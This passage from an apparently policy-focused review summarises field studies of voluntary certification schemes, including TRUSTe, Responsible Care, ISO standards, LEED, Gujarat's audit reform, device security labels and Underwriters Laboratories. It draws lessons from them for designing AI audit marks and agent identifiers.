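| Email authentication | DMARC on 0.5% of popular domains (2014), 5.1% (2018) | Google's and Yahoo's rules for bulk senders (2024) | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, by Google's count | Gatekeepers | Web Bot Auth |
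| DNSSEC | About 1% of .com, .net and .org domains | Discounts for registrars in some countries | 55% of .se domains, but about 1% of .org | Price, paid to intermediaries | Identifier that a hosting company adds by default |
| MANRS | No members (2014) | Outreach and a programme for cloud companies | About 870 networks (2022) | Operators' own interest; cause of members' better conduct unclear | Audit mark without an auditor |
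| Robots.txt and Do Not Track | Almost no blocks on AI crawlers (early 2023) | AI companies' crawlers; a browser default for Do Not Track | GPTBot blocked on 10.6% of top sites (2025); Do Not Track abandoned | Free to send, but no gatekeeper behind it | Statement of an agent's purpose |
| CVE | 321 entries, all by MITRE (1999) | Software makers may number their own flaws (2016) | 408 organisations, writing 84% of entries (2024) | Network effects, then lower effort | Registry of AI incidents |
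| LEI | About 530,000 codes (September 2017) | EU rule against trading without a code | About 1.2 million (mid-2018) | Legal duty on brokers | Registry of agents' owners |

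## What field studies of certificates and quality labels found

Members of MANRS protected their addresses better than other networks did, but nobody could say how much of the difference came from membership. The same question applies to privacy seals, chemical safety codes and management certificates. Researchers have studied these schemes for longer, often using pollution records or safety ratings that the scheme owners did not produce. In two of the best-known cases, worse firms were more likely to join.

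### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe began certifying websites' privacy practices in the late 1990s, and certified sites could show its seal on their registration and checkout pages. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether the seal identified safer sites. He used ratings of about half a million of the most visited websites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages sent to it. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

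| Websites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is good only if good sites hold it more often than bad ones. In Edelman's data, 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy ones, so a user who saw it should have trusted the site less. The gap remained when he controlled for popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

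The study measured selection by a standard that TRUSTe did not apply. TRUSTe's rules covered what a site disclosed about personal data, but they did not limit the number of emails it sent or ban adware. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and its privacy policy allowed it to pass addresses on. After the testers gave it an address, they received 485 emails a week. A poor rating therefore does not prove that a site broke TRUSTe's rules, though most users would have expected the seal to rule out such a site.

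TRUSTe also did little to find violations. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, so its certificates were close to self-attestation. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year for certification, and TRUSTe earned nothing from applicants it rejected.

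The share of untrustworthy members grew over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8 percent of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4 percent in the table covers only members among the most visited sites.) Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. The trend fits his explanation for why a misleading seal can survive, which is that well-behaved companies founded the scheme and gave it a good reputation, and worse companies could use that reputation until users noticed who was joining.

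TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change something before it passed. Both sides could be right, because Edelman compared members with non-members, while TRUSTe described what members did to get in. A site can rewrite its privacy policy to satisfy a certifier and still send 485 emails a week. However, TRUSTe's later record does not support its claims of rigour. In 2014 it agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped the promised annual recheck of certified sites more than 1,000 times.

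The BBBOnLine privacy seal, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules. Three of the 287 members in the table were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate, but a difference that small could be chance. The scheme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually closed to new ones. The Bureau's less demanding "reliability" seal had some fifty thousand members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal.

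Edelman thinks the TRUSTe seal must have been worth its price, because hundreds of firms renewed it each year and could easily test whether it raised sales. The Chrome experiment is a reason to doubt this argument, since companies also paid for years to display a verified name that users ignored. Edelman also cites stronger evidence from price-comparison sites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

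### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They called for continued cuts in waste, for example, without specifying their size. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked the results, and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

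King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. US law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the data covered both members and non-members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Large, well-known companies joined more often, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that polluted more than was normal for their size and sector also joined more often. They could hope to learn from cleaner members, but membership also gave them some protection, because they could point to a recognised code after an accident.

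King and Lenox compared how quickly members and non-members reduced their emissions. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. In their main firm-level estimate, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about 2. One interpretation is that the programme drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. Another is that members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start.

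The result is less certain when researchers compare each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms. Members still progressed more slowly relative to their sectors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They also distrust the figures King and Lenox used to estimate yearly output, because a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

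Their own method deals with selection by using a company's other plants. For example, if local rules force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership then costs it less, so it is more likely to join, but the rules do not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant becomes cleaner after the company joins, membership is a plausible cause. The method assumes that the company doesn't use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana.

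Researchers later applied similar methods to accidents, and to the outside certification that became compulsory for members in 2005. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, the new rules required auditors to certify both headquarters and plants, and companies to report their performance to the association for publication. The main studies are *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018).

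| Study | Sample | What it tested | Members compared with other plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Membership without outside checks | Slower improvement, though less certain within firms |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 2,735 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership without certification | No cut in pollution per employee; 7–9% more toxic air pollution in several estimates |
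| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership without certification | 69% fewer accidents, or much less by another method |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Compulsory outside certification | No detectable effect on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Compulsory outside certification | No detectable effect on accidents |

The published version of the second study estimated a larger increase in pollution, 15.9 percent. The same two researchers nevertheless estimated that members had 69 percent fewer accidents, a fall from about 4.3 a year per 100 plants to about 1.3. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or around 15 percent. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

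Members may have prevented accidents but neglected pollution because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and stops its production, while toxic releases mostly harm the neighbours. If so, a company will use the advice in a voluntary code when doing so protects the company itself.

The certification results are the most awkward for advocates of audit marks, because certification added the outside checks that critics had said the programme lacked. Members hired the auditors, who checked a management system, as auditors do for ISO/IEC 42001. The studies could also have missed a modest effect. But they cover hundreds of plants over 15 years, so a large effect on conduct is unlikely.

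Responsible Care may have worked better at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and that this harm decreased once the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members benefit from this protection even if none of them pollutes less.

### ISO 9000 and growth

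ISO 9000 is the family of quality-management standards that includes ISO 9001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company organises its work, not how good its products must be. In 2006 Ann Terlaak and Andrew King published a study of whether certification helps a factory sell more. They followed American factories for 11 years and compared those that were certified with those that weren't, before and after certification.

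Terlaak and King found that factories grew faster after ISO 9000 certification, and that improvements in their operations did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers, which fits signalling, since a certificate is worth more when buyers know less. Terlaak and King therefore measured the reward for joining, which helps explain why ISO 9000 spread, but their result doesn't show that certified factories made better products.

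*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* compared publicly traded manufacturers with similar uncertified companies between 1987 and 1997. Certified companies performed better financially after their first certificate. The timing and size of the gain depended on how the researchers chose the comparison companies, but every choice showed a clear gain three years after certification. Selection could still explain the gain, because a company may seek its first certificate when its managers are already reorganising the business or expect to expand into new markets.

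A certificate this profitable will also attract companies that want it without doing the work. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral (2019) interviewed 40 senior quality managers, consultants and auditors in China, which has by far the most ISO 9001 certificates. Practitioners there doubt how reliable certification is. The interviews can't measure how many certificates are undeserved. But if certificates become unreliable in a country with so many holders, foreign buyers lose the information they were paying for.

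### ISO 14001 and the idea of a club

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, the quality management standard. It requires a company to set environmental objectives, train staff, assign responsibilities and audit itself, but it sets no limit on pollution. An outside certifier checks that the company meets these requirements.

In 2005 Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared emissions at more than 3,000 American plants, all major sources of air pollution under federal law. Plants certified to a voluntary management standard reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Potoski and Prakash allowed for each plant's earlier emissions and record of obeying the law, and they tried to separate the effects of certification from the decision to certify. Their study is the best-known evidence that such a standard can change conduct.

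They explain the result by treating a voluntary programme as a club. Members of a swimming club share a pool that outsiders can't use, and members of an environmental programme share its good name. Each member can benefit from the name without leaving less of it for the others, but one member's bad behaviour can damage it for all.

Suppose a club has 100 members and its reputation is worth 10 to each of them. Each member that ignores the rules saves 5 but lowers the reputation's value by 0.1 for everyone. A single cheat gains 4.9, so each member has a reason to cheat. If all 100 cheat, each saves 5 but loses 10. The club therefore needs a way to punish cheats, even though every member wants the reputation to survive.

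Potoski and Prakash list three tools for enforcing a program's rules, which they call swords: outside audits, public disclosure of what the audits find, and penalties. ISO 14001 has only the audits, and the early Responsible Care program had none of the three. In their theory, strict rules also lead fewer companies to join. This happened to BBBOnLine, while TRUSTe kept its rules loose and grew.

The main doubt about the ISO 14001 result is selection. A company that has already decided to clean up may also get the certificate, so its emissions could fall after certification without the certificate being the cause. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, add that adopting a management system and certifying it are separate acts. If a plant's system reduced pollution at once, but the plant sought the certificate only three years later, after winning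 a foreign customer who can't easily visit, a study that starts counting at certification would miss the improvement. King and colleagues expect companies to certify mainly to reassure buyers who are far away or have reason to fear being cheated, which has little to do with how much the company pollutes.

The later history of Responsible Care strengthens the doubt. Plants chose individually whether to get ISO 14001 certification, so the most willing certified first. In the same period, Responsible Care required certification for all its members, including those that would never have volunteered, and researchers found no effect. The two schemes differ in other ways, and Responsible Care members had already had 15 years to make the easy improvements. Still, the evidence for outside audits is weaker where members could not choose whether to be certified.

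### Buildings just above the line

LEED gives buildings points for features such as efficient heating, recycled materials and bicycle storage. Under the version introduced in 2009, a building needs 40 of 110 points for the basic certificate, 50 for silver, 60 for gold and 80 for platinum.

In 2014 Daniel Matisoff, Douglas Noonan and Anna Mazzolini found that the scores cluster at or just above the minimum for each level. If builders chose features only for their practical value, the scores would be spread fairly smoothly. A builder who expects 57 points has a good reason to find 3 more and reach the level that starts at 60, while one who already has 62 gains nothing visible from a 63rd. The pattern is strong evidence that the award itself influences what builders do, because no other benefit of a building jumps at exactly 60 points.

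A LEED certificate is limited evidence of a better environment, since a builder who is 3 points short will usually look for the cheapest 3. A 2009 analysis by Guy Newsham and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council compared the measured energy use of 100 LEED buildings with that of similar ordinary buildings. The LEED buildings used 18 to 39 percent less energy per unit of floor area on average, but 28 to 35 percent of them used more than their counterparts. The level of the award had little connection with energy use. The lower average might also reflect owners who would have built efficiently without certification.

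A pass-or-fail AI mark would give developers the same reason to stop improving once they pass. A developer whose chatbot barely passes a test for harmful answers would gain no further recognition by halving its failure rate. Publishing the rate alongside the mark would reward further improvement and show customers who had only just passed.

### Changing who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain polluting plants must have an environmental audit every year. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, as AI companies do with their certifiers. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years. In that half, auditors could not choose their clients, a central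 fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their skill.

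Plants with the new kind of audit also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest effect that came mostly from the worst polluters. Because plants were assigned to the new system at random, selection can't explain this, and the trial is much stronger evidence about conduct than the studies of Responsible Care or ISO 14001. It can't show which of the changes to the audits mattered most, because the plants got them all together.

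The audits were compulsory, however, and the regulator could punish plants that polluted too much, so a plant that disliked its new auditor could not refuse the audit. In a voluntary scheme, plants could leave or never join, and the dirtiest plants, where the trial had most of its effect, would be the most likely to do so. An AI scheme could copy the central fund and the random assignment, and Anthropic has already suggested a common fund to pay evaluators. Without a legal duty, whether developers stayed would depend on what they would lose by leaving.

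### Security labels for devices

Governments have tried voluntary labels for internet-connected devices such as cameras and smart locks. These labels resemble what advocates propose for AI, because buyers can't see how secure a device is and its failures often harm other people, for instance when criminals use hijacked cameras to attack websites.

Finland's communications agency, Traficom, started its label in November 2019 with three products. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency followed in October 2020 and had labelled more than 200 products within about two years, while the Finnish list grew far more slowly. The two countries had similar populations, but Singapore made joining easier. It waived the application fee for the first year and offered four levels. The lower two rely largely on the manufacturer's own declaration, and the upper two require laboratory tests. When the countries agreed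 to recognise each other's labels in 2021, they treated the Finnish label as equal to Singapore's third level, so Finland had no equivalent of the lower two.

Since April 2021, Singapore has also required home Wi-Fi routers to meet the standard for the lowest label level before they can be sold. Part of the uptake therefore comes from router makers, whose labels are not evidence of voluntary demand. The two counts measure how widely the labels have spread, but not whether labelled devices are hacked less often than unlabelled ones or whether makers improved their devices to get the label.

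The American version, the Cyber Trust Mark, shows how long a voluntary label can take to reach shops. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted its rules in March 2024, and the White House launched the mark in January 2025. Amazon and Best Buy supported it, but neither promised to refuse unmarked devices. The scheme relied on a private "lead administrator", and the FCC chose UL Solutions, the testing company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. The FCC then opened an inquiry into the company's ties to China, and UL Solutions gave up the role in December 2025, before any product carried the mark.

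Federal purchasing may still create demand for the mark. Presidents Biden and Trump both ordered changes to purchasing rules that would require companies selling such consumer devices to the federal government to have the mark from January 2027. Manufacturers who supply the government would then have a reason to apply even if shoppers did not recognise the label.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Advocates of AI certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as proof that a private mark can make a dangerous technology safe. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago for insurers and opened the laboratory the next year with funding from insurers. It tested products such as wires, switches and fire doors, and manufacturers could put its label on those that passed. No general federal law requires a UL mark on lamps or toasters, but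 many carry one.

Fire insurers were unusually well placed to promote such a mark. They insured the buildings, so they paid for fire damage whether or not anyone could prove a manufacturer was at fault. They also had contracts with the owners who chose the wiring, and could charge more for a risky building. Fires were common enough for insurers to learn from claims which products were dangerous.

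AI insurers are only partly in this position. An insurer that covers a company's losses from its own AI software can ask the company to buy audited software, much as a fire insurer could ask about wiring. But if someone else's AI agent breaks into the company's computers, the company's insurer pays for the damage and has no contract with the developer who could have prevented it. The developer's insurer has that contract, but it may pay for only a small part of the harm to outsiders.

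The law often leaves manufacturers that sell electrical equipment to builders or employers little choice but to have it certified. Insurers' organisations sponsored the model wiring rules that became the National Electrical Code, which cities and states adopted as law. Inspectors deciding whether equipment is acceptable usually look for the mark of a recognised laboratory. Federal safety rules also require such approval for much of the electrical equipment in workplaces.

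Retailers can act faster than legislators. After several hoverboards caught fire in 2015, Amazon asked sellers that December for proof that their boards met safety standards. UL published a standard for the boards' electrical systems early in 2016. In February, the federal consumer safety agency warned that boards that did not meet it posed an unreasonable risk of fire. Within weeks, the voluntary standard had become nearly compulsory. Since September 2023, New York City has banned the sale of electric bicycles not certified to a UL standard.

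The history of the UL mark is good evidence that a private mark can spread when insurers, shops and inspectors all look for it. It is harder to show how many fires the mark prevented, because wiring rules, circuit breakers and better materials spread over the same decades. The mark probably changed conduct, since manufacturers had to fix products that failed the test in order to sell them to many customers. UL could repeat a test on a switch and get nearly the same result, and the next switch from the factory would be almost identical, but a chatbot's answers vary with small changes in wording, and its developer can replace the underlying model overnight.

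### What the more successful schemes had in common

None of these schemes had every advantage, and the ones that clearly changed conduct relied partly on law. Some features still recur among the more successful schemes, and TRUSTe and early Responsible Care lacked most of them.

| Feature | Where it helped | AI schemes now |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor loses nothing by failing a client | Gujarat's central fund; UL in its early years, with insurers' money | Mostly missing: developers choose and pay their certifiers |
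| Somebody repeats the measurement | Gujarat's second inspections | Accreditors check certifiers' competence, but rarely retest the product |
| Somebody refuses products or firms without the mark | Retailers and building inspectors, for UL | Present in some purchasing reviews, seldom as an outright refusal |
| Better conduct saves the firm money | Fewer accidents at Responsible Care plants | Present for reliability and data security, weak for harm to strangers |
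| Buyers have few other sources of information | Growth after ISO 9000 certification | Present for small suppliers, less so for famous developers |

When large buyers refuse to deal with uncertified firms, careless firms seek certification too, which makes a strict assessor more necessary. Without such buyers, a strict assessor is likely to end up like BBBOnLine, with a small and fairly trustworthy membership that stops growing.

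Agent identifiers have an advantage over audit marks in the second row, because a website repeats the check every time it verifies a signature. The nearest equivalent for audit marks would be an independent laboratory that buys certified products and retests a random sample without warning the developer. A laboratory could retest a public chatbot this way without the developer's permission, although the chatbot's terms of use might forbid it.
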